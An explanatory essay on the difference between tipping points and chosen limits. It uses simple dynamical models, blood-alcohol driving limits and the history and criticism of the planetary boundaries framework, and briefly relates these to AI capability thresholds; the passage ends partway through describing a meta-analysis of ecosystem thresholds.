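# Chosen limits and tipping points: planetary boundaries and AI capability thresholds

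## What is the difference between a tipping point and a chosen limit?

Scientists and regulators often express danger as a number that a measured quantity should not pass, such as a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, a share of a forest cleared, or a level of alcohol in a driver's blood. Some of these numbers mark a point at which a system changes its behaviour by itself. Others are limits that people set on a continuously rising pressure because they judge the risk beyond them too high. In everyday language, people use "limit" and "threshold" for both.

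The difference between a tipping point and a chosen limit comes up in environmental scientists' debate over planetary boundaries, nine limits on human pressure on the Earth that researchers proposed in 2009. A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some regulators, set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards or a halt.

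### Three shapes of response

A control variable is the measured quantity on which someone might place a limit. The response is whatever changes as the control variable rises. For a lake, the control variable could be the amount of nutrients washing in from farmland, and the response could be the cloudiness of the water.

Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, describe three ways a system can respond to a change in a control variable. The response can be smooth, and in the simplest case proportional. Vegetation in northeast India comes close to this. Sarania, Guttal and Tamma (2022), in *The absence of alternative stable states in vegetation cover of northeastern India*, found that greenness in satellite images rises steadily with yearly rainfall up to about 2,000 mm and then levels off. The response can also be steep, with little change over most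 of the range and a lot over a short stretch. A steep response still has only one stable state for each value of the control variable, so the system retraces its path when the control variable falls again. In the third case, the response curve folds back on itself, so over part of the range the system has two stable states, and its history determines which one it occupies.

A minimal lake model in the same article shows how one mechanism can produce all of these shapes. Let x stand for the nutrients suspended in the water. They enter at a rate a, leave at a rate b for each unit present, and return through recycling within the lake, which switches on as x nears a certain level. With g for the strength of the recycling, the speed at which x changes is

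dx/dt = a − bx + g·f(x),

where f climbs from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. Without recycling, the lake settles at x = a/b, and doubling the inflow doubles the nutrients. Now take b = 1 and f(x) = x²/(x² + 1). At g = 1.4 the response is steep: at one point the nutrient level climbs eleven times as fast with the inflow as it would without recycling, yet it comes back down the same curve. Once g exceeds about 1.54, there is a range of x in which an extra unit of nutrients brings back more than one further unit through recycling, which is more than removal can take out. The curve folds and two stable states appear. According to Scheffer and colleagues, shallow lakes can have a pronounced fold of this kind, while deeper lakes may respond without one.

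The folded and steep curves can look alike in a record of measurements. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, point out that a sudden jump in a time series does not prove that a system has two stable states, because a steep response or a sudden step in the control variable would produce the same pattern. They hold that field data can give hints, but a good diagnosis needs experiments and models.

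### A tipping point in one equation

The standard model of a tipping point is

dx/dt = r + x − x³,

where x is the state of the system and r the control variable. The term x is a reinforcing feedback, which pushes the state further from zero in whichever direction it already lies. The term −x³ is a brake that outgrows the feedback when x becomes large. Climate researchers use the equation for ice sheets, ocean currents and rainforest. Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk (2025), in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, let x = −1 stand for the pre-industrial state of, say, the Greenland ice sheet and x = 1 for the state after its collapse. They scale r so that it reaches its critical value when global warming reaches the ice sheet's estimated critical temperature, somewhere between 0.8 and 3.0 °C.

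At r = 0, dx/dt is zero at x = −1, 0 and 1. The outer two values are stable. If something nudges x from −1 to −0.9, for example, dx/dt is negative and x falls back toward −1. The middle value is unstable, so any nudge away from it grows. Scheffer and Carpenter picture the state as a ball in a landscape, with the stable states as valleys and the unstable state as the hilltop between them.

Suppose the system starts in the lower valley, at x = −1, and r rises slowly from zero. The table gives the resting states for several values of r. The last column gives the resting state of a smooth system, described below, when its control variable p equals r.

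| r (or p) | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state | Smooth system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 0.3 |
| 0.384 | −0.60 | −0.55 | 1.15 | 0.384 |
| 0.386 | none | none | 1.16 | 0.386 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 | 0.5 |

For most of the rise in r, x changes little. The lower state drifts upward while the unstable state moves down to meet it. The system is at rest when r = x³ − x, and the two states meet at the local maximum of this expression. The slope there, 3x² − 1, is zero, so x = −1/√3, or about −0.58, and r = √(4/27), or about 0.385. Beyond that value of r, no resting state remains near the old one, and x climbs until it reaches the upper state at about 1.15.

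Lowering r to 0.38 does not bring the system back, because the upper state still exists there. As r falls, x follows the upper branch down, through 1 at r = 0, to 0.58 at r of about −0.385. The upper state vanishes only at that point, and x drops to about −1.15. Scientists call this gap between the r values of the forward and backward switches hysteresis. Because of hysteresis, a shallow lake that has turned cloudy can stay cloudy after its nutrient level falls below the point at which it collapsed. Scheffer and colleagues report that clear water returns only at substantially lower levels.

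A large enough disturbance can also push the system into the other state before r reaches 0.385. At r = 0, the disturbance has to move x by more than one unit, from −1 past the unstable state at 0. At r = 0.3, less than half a unit is enough. The tipping point is the value of r at which the current stable state disappears, so the system shifts without any disturbance.

Published definitions vary. Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025), in *Positive Tipping Points*, define a tipping point as the point beyond which self-propelling change leads to an alternative stable state, which fits the model. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) includes tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible. Including slow change is sound even under the narrow definition. At r = 0.395, just past the fold, x rises by only about 0.01 per unit of time as it passes −0.58, so the system has tipped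 well before a collapse is visible. Bdolach and colleagues run their simulations for 200,000 model years to give the Greenland ice sheet time to finish changing. Including reversible change is harder to justify. A system that returns along the same path as soon as the pressure eases has a steep response, and calling that a tipping point removes the distinction that warnings about irreversible loss depend on.

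### The same number on a smooth system

A system without feedback, dx/dt = p − x, where p is the control variable, always settles at x = p. We can still set a limit at p = 0.385, the value at which the tipping model tipped. Raising p from 0.384 to 0.386 moves x from 0.384 to 0.386, and lowering p again returns x to 0.384. In the tipping model, the same increase moves x from −0.60 to 1.16, and reversing it only lowers x to 1.15.

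A chosen limit is a value of the control variable that people pick because they judge the risk beyond it unacceptable. The line at 0.385 is a chosen limit because nothing about the equation dx/dt = p − x singles out that number, and whoever drew the line could have put it at 0.3.

A speed limit is a chosen limit. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a car at 51 has about 4 percent more kinetic energy than a car at 50, which has about 4 percent more than a car at 49. The physics of a crash does not change abruptly at the limit.

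The legal limit on a driver's blood alcohol is another example, and here the risks have been measured. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) describes a study in Virginia Beach in which research teams went to crashes around the clock for 20 months and tested the drivers. A week after each crash, they tested other drivers who passed the same spot at the same hour and in the same direction. After adjusting for age and gender, the researchers estimated that a driver with 0.05 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood was about 2 times as likely to crash as a sober driver. The risk was 3.2 times as high at 0.07, 3.9 times at 0.08, which is the legal limit in most of the United States, and 4.7 times at 0.09. These figures come from a smooth curve fitted to the data, which could hide a small step. The curve is also unreliable at the bottom, where it gives drivers at 0.01 about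 half the risk of sober ones. Between 0.05 and 0.10, though, risk climbs steeply on both sides of the legal limit.

Legislatures can change the legal alcohol limit for drivers, but not the point at which an ice sheet becomes unstable. According to the motoring organisation AAA (2026), only 18 US states and Washington, D.C. had a limit of 0.08 in October 2000, when a federal law began to press states to adopt it. The rest had 0.10. By 2004 all of them had adopted 0.08, although the effect of alcohol on the body had not changed. The limit is 0.02 in Sweden and 0.03 in Japan, according to *Impact of a New Law to Reduce the Legal Blood Alcohol Concentration*, and 0.05 in Utah, according to the National Safety Council's *Impairment Begins with the First Drink*.

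Punishing a driver at 0.081 but not one at 0.079 needs some justification, since their risks hardly differ. Part of the justification is practical. Before numerical limits, some countries punished people for being drunk in charge of a vehicle. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* notes that this offence was hard to enforce and missed many impaired drivers who were far from drunk. With a numerical limit, the police have something to measure and drivers can know in advance what the law requires.

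A limit of 0.15 would permit a twelvefold crash risk, while a limit of zero would penalise people whose added risk is small or uncertain. Somewhere in between, a stricter rule stops adding enough safety to justify its burden, and countries that weigh safety and burden differently will choose different limits. Neighbouring values work almost equally well, so the exact figure is partly a convention. Evidence about how fast the risk grows supports having a limit in that range much more strongly than it supports any one figure.

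### A chosen limit in front of a tipping point

Someone who knows or suspects that a tipping point lies ahead can set a chosen limit some distance before it. Researchers have done this for the Amazon rainforest. The forest recycles its own rain, so losing trees dries the region and can kill more trees. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* (Flores, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) cites a vegetation model in which forest death speeds up once people have cleared 20 percent of the original area, and proposes a safe limit at 10 percent.

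For rainfall, the danger is too little. Below about 1,000 mm a year, forest becomes rare and unstable, and between 1,000 and 1,800 mm, both forest and land with few trees can persist. They put the safe limit at 1,800 mm, the upper edge of the range in which fire or drought could turn forest into land with few trees.

This way of setting limits is precautionary. It places the limit at the cautious end of the range in which a tipping point or a dangerous level may lie, so that people hold back before they have proof of where the danger begins. Flores and colleagues do this by taking the most conservative threshold from a range wherever confidence is low. The drawback is that people also give up some activity that would have done no lasting harm.

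Clearing has already taken 13 percent of the original Amazon forest, which is past the proposed limit of 10 percent. The forest as a whole did not change state at 10 percent, and nobody had predicted that it would. Clearing did bring it closer to a suspected tipping point at 20 percent, but that figure comes from a single model, so the position of the tipping point is uncertain. If the true tipping point is much higher, or does not exist, the limit could still be sensible, but it would have to be justified by the gradual damage that clearing does. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) makes the same distinction between fact and choice, calling thresholds "intrinsic features" of systems and boundaries "human-determined values".

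AI capability thresholds are certainly human-determined in this sense, since companies and regulators write them. A threshold might be set below a real tipping point, such as a level of ability beyond which some process involving AI starts to amplify itself. Or it might mark a chosen level of a risk that rises smoothly, or steeply, with ability, as the alcohol limit does. It is an open question which applies, and the answer may differ between thresholds.

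Whether a threshold is a tipping point or a chosen limit also affects what kind of warning is possible. As systems approach some kinds of tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, and this slowing can serve as a warning. The system dx/dt = p − x recovers at the same speed on both sides of its chosen limit at 0.385, so its recovery speed can't show that the limit is near. If AI thresholds are chosen limits of this kind, warning has to come from measuring the ability itself and comparing it with the chosen value.

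## Do planetary boundaries mark tipping points?

Planetary boundaries are chosen limits. For climate change, the scientists who proposed them set the limit short of suspected tipping points. For most of the other processes, they knew of no global tipping point. Critics have argued for more than a decade that the framework depends on global tipping points. Its main authors, Johan Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen, rejected that reading in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* in 2017, although they and their institutions have not always distinguished boundaries from tipping points in public.

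Rockström and colleagues introduced the framework in 2009. They named nine kinds of change that could push the Earth out of its present state: climate change, ocean acidification, loss of stratospheric ozone, interference with the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, freshwater use, land use, biodiversity loss, aerosol particles in the air, and chemical pollution. They proposed numerical boundaries for the first seven. They estimated that humanity had already crossed the boundaries for climate, biodiversity and nitrogen.

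### How the 2009 authors placed a boundary

For each process, Rockström and colleagues looked for a control variable that applies to the whole process, tracks change reliably and is supported by good data. They chose pragmatically, so the variables differ in kind. The nitrogen variable measures a human activity, the conversion of nitrogen gas into reactive forms such as fertiliser, while the biodiversity variable measures the damage itself, as a rate of extinction.

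They then estimate a zone of uncertainty, the range in which a threshold or a dangerous level probably lies, and put the boundary at the cautious end. The climate boundary is a concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in parts per million (ppm). Evidence from the past 65 million years suggests that the planet was largely free of ice until CO2 fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues inferred that raising CO2 back to between 350 and 550 ppm could eventually destroy some ice sheets. They therefore set the boundary at 350 ppm, when the actual concentration was already 387 ppm.

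They acknowledge that the real tipping point could be higher than the one inferred by reading the record in reverse. Because of hysteresis, an existing ice sheet may survive at a concentration at which a new one would not form. But they also argue for caution because, in climate models of the time, doubling CO2 caused about 3 °C of warming, and including slow feedbacks such as shrinking ice sheets raises that estimate to about 6 °C.

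Evidence alone does not settle where a boundary goes. Rockström and colleagues write that fixing a safe distance "involves normative judgments" about how societies deal with risk. They say the choice of which processes get a boundary depends on what people regard as unacceptable change. The position of each boundary depends on how much risk the global community will accept and how well societies, such as coastal communities facing a rising sea, could cope with the consequences. They also count only changes that today's decisions can influence, within what they call an "ethical time horizon".

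People who agreed entirely on the evidence could still adopt different limits, because they might accept different levels of risk. Suppose the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between 350 and 550 ppm. Reaching a limit of 400 ppm would then carry a one-in-four chance of crossing the threshold, and reaching 450 ppm an even chance. These probabilities are only illustrative, since Rockström and colleagues gave none.

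The authors also had to choose which state of the planet to protect, and they chose the Holocene, the warm and fairly stable period of roughly the last 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. Few people would object to keeping a climate in which agriculture works, but the Holocene record is evidence only that those conditions suit civilisation. It doesn't show how far outside them civilisation could still do well.

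Rockström and colleagues contrasted their climate boundary with the target of limiting warming to 2 °C, which rests partly on a view of what is politically realistic. They did not consider political feasibility, but they still had to judge how much risk is acceptable. Their boundary is therefore less of a political compromise than the 2 °C target, but it is just as much a choice.

They also set each boundary on the assumption that people had crossed none of the others, although by their own count people had already crossed three. They expected crossing one boundary to shift the others, so by their reasoning some of the numbers were probably too lenient when they were published.

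### Which boundaries have a threshold behind them

In the 2009 paper, Rockström and colleagues separate processes with sharp thresholds at continental or planetary scale from slow processes for which they had no evidence of such thresholds. They argue that the slow processes matter because they weaken the planet's ability to absorb shocks and because many local collapses can add up to a global problem.

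The table lists their proposals beside the numbers in *Planetary Health Check 2025*, an annual assessment that Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025) published for the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The assessment divides the scale with two lines, the boundary and a high-risk line. Risk increases beyond the boundary, and beyond the high-risk line Sakschewski and colleagues see a strong possibility of severe and irreversible damage.

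| Process | 2009 boundary (zone of uncertainty) | Global threshold, in the 2009 authors' judgment | 2025 boundary; high-risk line | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | CO2 at 350 ppm (350–550) | Several, in parts of the climate system | 350 ppm; 450 ppm | 423 ppm |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation at 80% of pre-industrial level (80–70%) | Likely | 2.86; 2.75 | 2.84 |
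| Ozone loss | 5% (5–10%) | Well established | 277 Dobson units; 263 | 285.7 |
| Phosphorus | 10 times the natural flow into the ocean (10–100 times) | Highly probable, timing very uncertain | 6.2 million tonnes a year on cropland; 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Nitrogen | 35 million tonnes fixed a year (about 35–49) | Unknown | 62 million tonnes; 82 | 165 |
| Freshwater | 4,000 km³ consumed a year (4,000–6,000) | Regional ones exist | 12.9% of land with disturbed river flow; 50% | 22.6% |
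| Land use | 15% of ice-free land under crops (15–20%) | Unlikely, regional ones likely | 75% of original forest remaining; 54% | 59% |
| Biodiversity loss | 10 extinctions per million species a year (10–100) | Likely at local and regional scales | 10; 100 | 100–1,000 |
| Aerosols | None | Unknown | Difference in optical depth between hemispheres of 0.10; 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Chemical pollution | None | Unknown | 0% of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing; no second line | Crossed |

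Climate is the clearest case of a chosen limit set short of tipping points. But the 2009 paper did not always tie a boundary to a global threshold, even where it described that threshold as likely or well established.

Ocean acidification has a threshold that is easy to define. Corals and many shellfish build with aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate, and unprotected shells dissolve when its saturation in seawater drops below 1. Some organisms are harmed well above that level, so "Planetary Boundaries: Exploring the Safe Operating Space for Humanity" sets the boundary at 80 percent of the pre-industrial average of 3.44, or about 2.75, and calls this a "subjective value".

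The Antarctic ozone hole was a clear and unexpected case of crossing a threshold. Chlorine compounds combined with clouds in very cold air, and ozone practically vanished from the lower stratosphere each spring. Yet the authors set their boundary for ozone outside the polar regions, because thinning there would harm many more people and ecosystems. They found "no clear threshold" for that ozone, although their own summary table describes the threshold as well established. They chose a variable with larger consequences over one with a tipping point.

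The phosphorus boundary is far above a suspected tipping point. In the distant past, large parts of the deep ocean lost their oxygen, possibly because more phosphorus washed in from the land and fed a self-reinforcing cycle. Modelling suggests that a sustained increase of only 20 percent over the natural inflow could have been enough. By 2009 people had already raised the inflow to eight or nine times the natural level. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at ten times because they judged a full collapse of ocean oxygen to be more than 1,000 years away. In their model, a tenfold inflow lasting 1,000 years raises the oxygen-free share of the ocean from 0.14 to 0.22. The share keeps rising for another 1,000 years after the inflow returns to normal, but the ocean does not lose all its oxygen.

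The current boundary for chemical pollution is not based on a threshold. Its control variable, the share of synthetic chemicals that companies release without adequate safety testing, reflects how well governments regulate industry. Zero is a sensible target, but no physical system changes state when the share rises above zero.

### How the lines have moved

The CO2 boundary has stayed at 350 ppm in every edition. The 2015 edition, led by Steffen, lowered the top of the zone of uncertainty from 550 to 450 ppm, citing observed changes in the climate. The CO2 concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987 and has now reached a record 426 ppm, according to the newest Planetary Health Check (cited in Thompson, 2026, *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*).

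In 2009, the land-use boundary was 15 percent of ice-free land under crops. Crops covered about 12 percent, which left room for another 400 million hectares. The 2015 edition switched to the share of original forest that remains, because forests influence the climate more strongly than other land cover does, and set the boundary at 75 percent. It also listed land use as crossed for the first time, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre then counted four of the nine boundaries as crossed. People did clear more land between 2009 and 2015, but the change of variable accounts for most of the shift in status. The two variables can change independently, since clearing a forest for cattle reduces forest without adding cropland.

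The biodiversity boundary is still set at the same number, but much of its meaning has changed. In the fossil record, between 0.1 and 1 species per million die out each year. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 10, within an order of magnitude of that background rate. They called the extinction rate an interim indicator because scientists could not yet measure how biodiversity regulates the planet as a whole. According to Future Earth's *A planetary boundary for biodiversity* (2015), a meeting in early 2012 led to a paper on the weaknesses of the extinction rate. The 2015 edition of the framework drew on that paper and renamed the boundary "biosphere integrity", with one measure for genetic diversity and another for how well ecosystems function.

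The extinction rate is still the proxy for genetic diversity. For ecosystem functioning, the 2015 framework used an index of how abundant species are compared with an undisturbed habitat, with a boundary at 90 percent. By 2025 that index had been replaced by the share of plant growth that people take, measured against pre-industrial growth. The boundary is 10 percent, the high-risk line is 20 percent, and the current value is 30 percent.

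In 2025, ocean acidification became the seventh planetary boundary to be crossed, with a measured saturation of 2.84 against a boundary of 2.86. The 2009 boundary works out at about 2.75, which the ocean would not yet have crossed. If the boundary is still set at 80 percent of the pre-industrial level, the estimate of that level must have risen from 3.44 to almost 3.6. Seawater has certainly become more acidic since 2009, but whether it had crossed the boundary in 2025 also depended on where scientists set the boundary that year.

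The nitrogen boundary has been loosened from 35 million tonnes a year to 62 million. People now fix 165 million tonnes a year, which exceeds both limits. Rockström and colleagues had called their original number "a first guess only", describing it both as a quarter of what people then fixed and as a quarter of what land ecosystems fix naturally. After the 2009 paper, other scientists published detailed criticism of the nutrient boundaries, and the framework's developers credit such criticism with improving their definitions and numbers.

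An online dashboard built on the framework of Rockström and colleagues warns that each edition applies its own definitions, so a reading can move "because the science moved rather than because the planet did". New evidence can also shift the estimate of a real tipping point, so revision alone does not make a boundary arbitrary. But replacing cropland with forest as the measure was a decision about which kind of damage to track, and a better measurement of cropland could not have settled it.

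### The dispute over global tipping points

Many early readers thought the boundaries were thresholds. According to Discover's *About Those Tipping Points*, *Nature* printed seven commentaries on the proposal in 2009 and asked whether science understood the Earth well enough to know its limits. In *Thresholds risk prolonged degradation*, Schlesinger (2009) objected that thresholds comfort decision-makers, who prefer clear pass-or-fail results to disputed judgments. He feared that people would keep polluting until they neared the limit. *Boundary issues*, a commentary in *Environmental Research Letters*, also treated the boundaries as points of no return.

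Another early objection concerned the numbers. Legal Planet's *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* (2009) called the extinction boundary a "complete shot in the dark" presented as a firm limit, which readers could easily pick up without the uncertainty. That criticism of the presentation has held up well. The planetary boundaries paper did include a wide zone of uncertainty and a list of caveats, but most later coverage reports only how many boundaries humanity has crossed.

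By 2012, WWF and Oxfam had embraced the planetary boundaries idea, and it had entered the text that governments were negotiating for the Rio+20 summit, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Planetary Boundaries*. The institute, an American research group, published a critique to coincide with the summit. According to Rockström, Richardson and Steffen, the institute mistakenly treated the boundaries as tipping points.

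One of the institute's researchers then co-wrote a more detailed scientific argument, *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (Brook, Ellis and colleagues, 2013). They accept that local ecosystems can tip but doubt that life on land as a whole can, at least on any timescale shorter than a geological one. Their definition of a tipping point includes steep responses that reverse, so they doubt that the global total would respond steeply at all, not only that it would fold.

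For a global jump, they say, regions would have to come under similar pressure and respond to it in similar ways, or strong connections would have to carry change from one region to the next. A small model shows why. It has many regions, each of which collapses when the pressure on it reaches its own critical level. These levels are spread evenly over a range of width w that starts at r₀. If the regions do not affect one another, the fraction m that has collapsed at pressure r is (r − r₀)/w. With w = 10, each extra unit of pressure makes another 10 percent of the regions collapse, so the global total rises in a straight line even though each region collapses abruptly.

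Now let the collapsed regions add to the pressure on all the others, by an amount J times m. Then m = (r − r₀ + Jm)/w, and solving for m gives

m = (r − r₀)/(w − J).

At J = 5, each unit of pressure brings down 20 percent of the regions. At J = 9, the response is steep enough that all of them collapse within a single unit. When J is greater than w, the first collapse triggers the next, and so on until every region has collapsed. The regions then recover only after the pressure has fallen below r₀ by J − w. The world as a whole then has a tipping point, with hysteresis, even if no single region has one.

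Brook and colleagues argue, in effect, that w is large and J is small. In some models, the Amazon shifts to savanna at 3 to 4 °C of warming, while northern forests may respond anywhere between 3 and 5 °C. Where breaking up a habitat has a threshold effect on its species, the threshold tends to be at 10 to 30 percent of the original habitat remaining, but it varies with the landscape and the species, partly because land that blocks one species can be habitat for another. Total plant growth on land stayed roughly stable over the previous half-century while land use reached its highest level in history. Connections between continents are weak, they argue, because oceans and mountains separate them, and shifting vegetation releases CO2 more slowly and in smaller amounts than people do.

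They mention two counterexamples. Snow geese fatten on farmland in the western United States, and their growing numbers have abruptly damaged ecosystems in the Arctic. About 200 million years ago, coral reefs seem to have disappeared suddenly worldwide, probably because volcanic CO2 made the whole ocean warmer and more acidic at once. In the terms of the model, the geese raise J, and the ocean-wide change makes w small. The argument is strong for land use and species loss, where conditions differ from place to place. But it relies on known connections being weak, so it can't rule out a global tipping point, only show that one is unlikely.

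Lenton, who co-wrote the 2009 boundaries paper, and Williams reached a compatible conclusion in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points* (2013). They argue that past global tipping points were rare and arose from the coupled dynamics of the whole planet, not from weakly connected local ecosystems. If they are right, a global tipping point is much more likely to arise through changes in the climate or the oceans than through land use or extinctions alone.

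Terry Hughes, another co-author of the 2009 paper, and his colleagues replied to Brook's group. According to Rockström, Richardson and Steffen's summary, they denied that the framework had ever proposed a tipping point for the whole biosphere, and they presented evidence that ecosystems can have several stable states. They also pointed to emerging research suggesting that a planetary tipping point for biodiversity might exist. These positions are logically consistent, but a reader could conclude from them that the framework's defenders thought a tipping point possible and would have welcomed evidence of one.

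### Montoya, Donohue and Pimm against the framework

The sharpest exchange began with Montoya, Donohue and Pimm's *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), whose subtitle calls the science implausible and the policies pernicious. The three ecologists read the framework as claiming that global processes very generally have tipping points. They find no evidence of one for biodiversity, and they point out that the extinction rate is poorly defined.

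A group of 10,000 species, roughly the number of birds, illustrates their complaint about the rate. One extinction in a single year is a rate of 100 per million species per year, while one extinction in ten years is a rate of 10. Whether the group is over the boundary therefore depends on the averaging period, which the 2009 paper did not specify. Montoya and colleagues add that Polynesians who reached Hawaii some 1,500 years ago wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate for those decades would have been exceptional, yet no global collapse followed.

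The 2015 edition of the framework acknowledged that some of its processes have no single global threshold. Montoya and colleagues took this as an admission that the boundaries are arbitrary. They argue that including processes that change gradually does not save the framework, because a boundary that can be set either before a sudden collapse or partway through a gradual change adds no insight about either.

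Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied that the critics had attacked a claim the framework does not make. They quoted the 2015 edition, which says that a boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". They wrote that most of the processes probably have no global threshold, and that where one exists, they place the boundary away from it. They also suspected the critics of relying on secondary sources. This has some basis, since Montoya and colleagues cite a WWF report for the claim about tipping points, although they also cite the 2015 edition.

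*Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, by Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, quotes the framework's developers comparing a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near it. The comparison suits the climate boundary. But land use and nitrogen may have no cliff, so the comparison brings back the assumption the developers were trying to disown, that every boundary has a tipping point beyond it. A fence partway down a steepening slope would fit those boundaries better.

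Montoya and colleagues still objected that the extinction rate had turned into "genetic diversity", which nobody can measure across the planet, and that the terms kept changing. The 2015 edition counted the land-use boundary as crossed, so they overstated their case when they said that land use was nowhere near its boundary in any version. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied in *A doubly frustrating exchange* (2018) that a table in the 2015 edition defines every process, control variable, boundary and zone of uncertainty.

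The 2015 edition of the planetary boundaries framework set a measurable value for each boundary it quantified, so critics were wrong to call the framework undefined. But the biodiversity value is a proxy, and critics were reasonable to ask how closely it matches what it stands for.

### What the authors have written and said about tipping

The reply is accurate about the framework's formal definition. The 2009 paper already allowed for processes "without known thresholds" at continental or global scale, and it defined their boundaries as a safe distance from a dangerous level. It does not claim a known global tipping point for biodiversity.

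Other passages in the same paper, however, link the boundaries to thresholds. Rockström and colleagues introduce the boundaries as belonging to processes "associated with dangerous thresholds", and they ask what the planet's "non-negotiable" preconditions are. They write that all nine boundaries are meant to minimise the risk of crossing critical thresholds. On biodiversity, they explain that by undesired change they mean non-linear change at regional to global scales, and they say that humanity has entered "deep into a danger zone" in which such change cannot be ruled out. The 2017 statement that the framework contains no expectation of any threshold for biodiversity fits the 2015 edition better than the original.

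The critics also drew on Rockström's talks. Montoya and colleagues quote a talk about the boundaries in which he called the collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery in 1989 "a very precise tipping point". They object that the collapse looks like ordinary overfishing, because catches had already spiked to more than three times their long-run level in the 1960s and then fallen steeply. Rockström and his co-authors dismissed the critics' use of a different talk, given in 2017, saying it had nothing to do with planetary boundaries. But the critics also quote him, from one or both talks, as saying that nobody was arguing "that we got one of the nine wrong", which almost certainly refers to the nine boundaries.

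Organisations that work with the scientists have further blurred the distinction between boundaries and tipping points. The World Economic Forum's *From targets to action* (2025), an article about a launch at Davos with Rockström's institute, reported that humanity had breached "six of the nine planetary tipping points". It does not quote Rockström using that phrase. If six tipping points had been breached, six global systems would already be moving by themselves to new states, which nobody in the field believes. The glossary of the 2025 Planetary Health Check defines tipping points correctly in their own entry, but a few lines away it defines the boundaries as "thresholds". In *Diagnosing earth's tipping points*, Rockström writes more carefully that crossing boundaries increases the risk of irreversible tipping points.

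Richardson told *Scientific American* that crossing a boundary is like having high blood pressure, which does not guarantee a heart attack but makes one more likely. Doctors also chose the threshold for high blood pressure, and they have good reasons for treating people above it. The 2026 edition fits her description. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that four boundaries are now past the high-risk line and three are in the zone of increasing risk.

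Recent critics object less to the science of thresholds than to the authority that the boundaries carry. Weinkle, in an essay for the *Breakthrough Journal*, calls the framework a vehicle for political messaging with an air of objectivity. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) website lends her some support, because it presents the boundaries as "scientifically defined guardrails" and does not mention the judgments behind them. Her charge is weaker against the 2009 paper, which set out those judgments openly. Pimm has also returned to the subject, in a *Science Advances* paper with Davies and Gittleman. They call the ever-changing biodiversity boundaries inappropriate and misleading, and expect them to harm conservation on the ground.

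The newest proposal sets boundaries without estimating thresholds. In November 2026, Su, Rockström and colleagues suggested boundaries for the world's ice, snow and frozen ground, each placed at the edge of its Holocene range. Sea ice, for example, should cover at least 19.8 million km², but it covered 16.5 million in 2024. Ice sheets are among the best candidates for real tipping points, yet the boundary for land ice is set by the same rule, which puts 95 percent of Holocene values on the safe side. The other 5 percent lie beyond the boundary, and the Holocene did not end when they occurred. Su and colleagues rightly call these boundaries precautionary and provisional, since they mark unfamiliar conditions and do not estimate where collapse begins.

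The original case for global boundaries on nitrogen, freshwater, land use and biodiversity relies partly on thresholds at smaller scales. Rockström and colleagues argue that lakes, forests and coral reefs can each collapse abruptly, and that enough such collapses would concern everyone. They also concede that a global total is a crude guide to this risk, because the same amount of cropland or water use can be harmless in one place and ruinous in another. The argument is weaker if local collapses are uncommon, and Montoya and colleagues say that tipping points are rare in nature. If so, these boundaries would have to rest mainly on the gradual damage that people do both below and above them.

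## How often do ecosystems respond to pressure with a threshold?

No one has a reliable figure. Ecologists have documented abrupt shifts in many individual lakes, reefs and savannas. When they pool data from many ecosystems, they mostly find gradual change, but pooling would hide many thresholds if they existed.

The answer also depends on what counts as a threshold. Ecologists generally use the word for a level of pressure beyond which the response grows disproportionately, which covers both tipping points and steep responses. Some also count any change in the slope of the response. Thresholds in this broad sense could therefore be common even if tipping points are rare.

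### A test on 4,601 measurements

In 2020, a team led by the marine ecologist Helmut Hillebrand published a study based on meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many earlier ones) of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and species loss. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022) calls it a major synthesis effort. The team included Jose Montoya and Ian Donohue, two of the critics of the planetary boundary for biodiversity. Of 162 suitable meta-analyses, the team could use 24, because many of the others did not state how strong the pressure was, contained too few measurements or had no available data. They divided the 24 into 36 cases, each with one kind of pressure and one kind of response.

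The 4,601 measurements in these cases come from field experiments and observations. Each compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one using a log response ratio, the natural logarithm of the disturbed value divided by the undisturbed value. A ratio of 0 means no difference, 0.69 a doubling and −0.69 a halving. The team compared each ratio with the strength of the pressure, for example how many degrees an experiment warmed its plots. They studied how ecosystems function, such as how much plant matter they produce, but not changes in which species live there.

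If thresholds are common, weak pressures should leave almost all sites below their thresholds, and strong pressures should push many past them. At intermediate pressures, some sites will have shifted and others not, so responses should spread out and may fall into two groups. The team used three tests to look for these signs.

The first test, an averaged Kullback–Leibler divergence, detects any effect of pressure. It compares the distribution of responses y at each pressure x with the distribution of all responses regardless of pressure:

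KL = Σₓ P(x) · Σᵧ P(y|x) · log[P(y|x) / P(y)].

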